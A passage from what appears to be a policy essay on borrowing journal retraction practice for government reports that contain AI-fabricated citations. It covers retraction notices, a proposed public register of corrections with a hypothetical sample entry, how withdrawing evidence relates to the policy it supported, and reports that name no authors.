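The label probably has a limited effect. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, told the Academies' committee that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. That figure comes from a 2020 dentistry study, four years before NISO's standard, so it doesn't show whether consistent marking helps.

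### A published reason

COPE's chair complained that some notices announce a retraction without giving a reason. Under ICMJE's rules, the notice should explain why the journal retracted the article and give the article's full reference. COPE also lets journals name the person who raised the concern, if that person agrees.

Editors disagree about whether a retraction notice should name those responsible for the error. The Council of Science Editors recommends naming them, and COPE wants the notice to indicate when only some of the authors were at fault. Walsh and colleagues would have the journal identify the unreliable data without assigning blame, because editors are in no position to decide who is guilty, and trying to do so causes disputes and adds to the stigma of retraction.

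For official documents, that advice is right to leave out names but too restrictive about causes. Readers need to know which chapters a chatbot drafted, but not which junior official pasted in a reference. An office can publish this without identifying anyone, unless the team is so small that readers could work out who wrote each chapter.

Confidentiality can limit what a notice contains. NISO points out that a journal may need a university's consent before it publishes a finding of misconduct, and governments have similar duties to staff and suppliers. But the public can get information from a government in ways it can't from a private publisher. Deloitte's letter about its use of ChatGPT was released under freedom of information law, and a parliamentary committee got the West Midlands chief constable to correct his evidence about Copilot.

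### A shared register

A register for official reports would let librarians and search engines find corrections without checking thousands of websites. It depends on the other practices, since a register can't match a notice to a document that has no identifier, or list a fault that the office has not published.

No government in the cases above has a central database of corrections and withdrawals. US agencies post correction requests made under the Information Quality Act along with their replies, but each agency posts its own, and corrections that nobody formally requested aren't included. The closest proposal is the database of AI incidents in India's draft court rules, which would cover only the courts. NISO wrote its standard for "authored materials published as part of scholarly texts or serials", though it adds that the minimum metadata may be useful for other kinds of notice.

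An entry could be short. This one is for the hypothetical report on night buses:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | *Night Buses and Work*, Ministry of Transport, version 1.0 |
| Identifier | MOT-2026-014-v1 |
| Status | Corrected on September 28, 2026 |
| First warning | September 14, 2026 |
| Faults | Three fabricated, two misattributed and two unsupported citations |
| Claims removed | 4,000 jobs, and Recommendation 2 |
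| Who checked | Ministry staff who had not worked on the report |
| AI use | A chatbot drafted chapter 3 |
| Decisions that relied on the removed claims | None known |
| Replacement | MOT-2026-014-v2 |

The row on who checked the report lets readers judge the ministry's independence. Over a few years, the row on the first warning would provide the figures on delay that journals can't supply.

A national library or archive would be well suited to host a register of corrected and withdrawn government documents, because its staff already catalogue official publications. But a university or a group of journalists could also run one without a ministry's permission. Retraction Watch began as an outside project and built its database from notices that publishers had already issued. An outside register would miss silent corrections unless its staff also saved copies of reports and compared them,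 which software can do for a modest number of websites.

NISO warns that people and machines may take the absence of a label to mean that nobody has concerns, which may be false. Similarly, a ministry with no entries in a register of official documents might be careful, or it might not admit its errors. The register should therefore also record open complaints, marked as unconfirmed, along with any reply from the ministry.

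### A policy stays in force whatever its footnotes

Another objection to borrowing retraction from journals is that withdrawing a policy document doesn't end the policy. Scientists publish an article so that others can believe and use its findings, and a journal retracts it so that they stop. A policy has force because a minister, a cabinet or a parliament adopted it. If the Ministry of Transport withdrew its whole report on night buses, the buses would still run, because they depend on a budget and a contract. Retraction would then either achieve nothing or mislead people into thinking that the policy had ended.

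The objection is correct about what a retraction can do. It is a good reason to keep the evidence and the decision in separate documents, so that an office can withdraw the evidence without appearing to cancel the decision. The office should still withdraw false evidence, because officials may otherwise use it again for the next decision.

Under NISO's standard, a publisher tells the people responsible for work that relies heavily on a retracted article, if feasible, and they decide what to do about their own text. A ministry could likewise notify everyone who had used a withdrawn claim in a decision. Each decision-maker would then have, for example, 12 weeks to confirm, change or reopen the decision, and would have to publish the remaining evidence. The decision would stay in force in the meantime, so nobody would lose a grant or a permit just because the claim had been withdrawn.

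Some officials would treat the confirmation as a formality and attach the first real study they could find, so the rules for replacement citations would have to apply to it too. Many decisions also rest on values or an election promise, and if the decision-maker says so, removing a false study does not weaken the policy.

This solution doesn't work for documents whose evidence is part of the decision. A court's reasons or an agency's justification for a funding condition can affect whether the decision is lawful, so a register entry can't replace an appeal or a new order.

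### Documents without named authors

Journals also rely on named authors. Editors ask them for an explanation, send them the retraction notice before publishing it and expect them to answer for the result. Many government reports name only a department, so outsiders cannot verify who wrote them. Under COPE's authorship ground for retraction, an editor could retract such a report for that reason alone.

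The public can hold a department accountable even if it doesn't name its staff, because it has a budget, a minister and an address. But the department needs an internal record of who wrote and approved each chapter and which tools they used, so that the checker can question the right person.

The cases give little sign that anonymity makes departments more willing to correct their errors, probably because the embarrassment falls on the minister or the agency's head, who also decides whether to publish the notice. In theory, anonymity should help if stigma is the main obstacle in journals, since a scientist named on a paper can lose a career over a retraction, while an unnamed official has no public reputation to protect. But officials may still fear for their jobs, with good reason, as South Africa suspended two of them.

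Authors' names are still useful on some documents. If a department commissions outside experts and relies on their standing to persuade people, readers need the experts' names to judge their expertise and conflicts of interest. In November 2025, HHS named the people who wrote its report on gender dysphoria and released the peer reviewers' comments, according to a headline that Retraction Watch listed. A department that expects to release names and comments eventually should do so at publication, when reviewers' doubts can still affect how people use the report.
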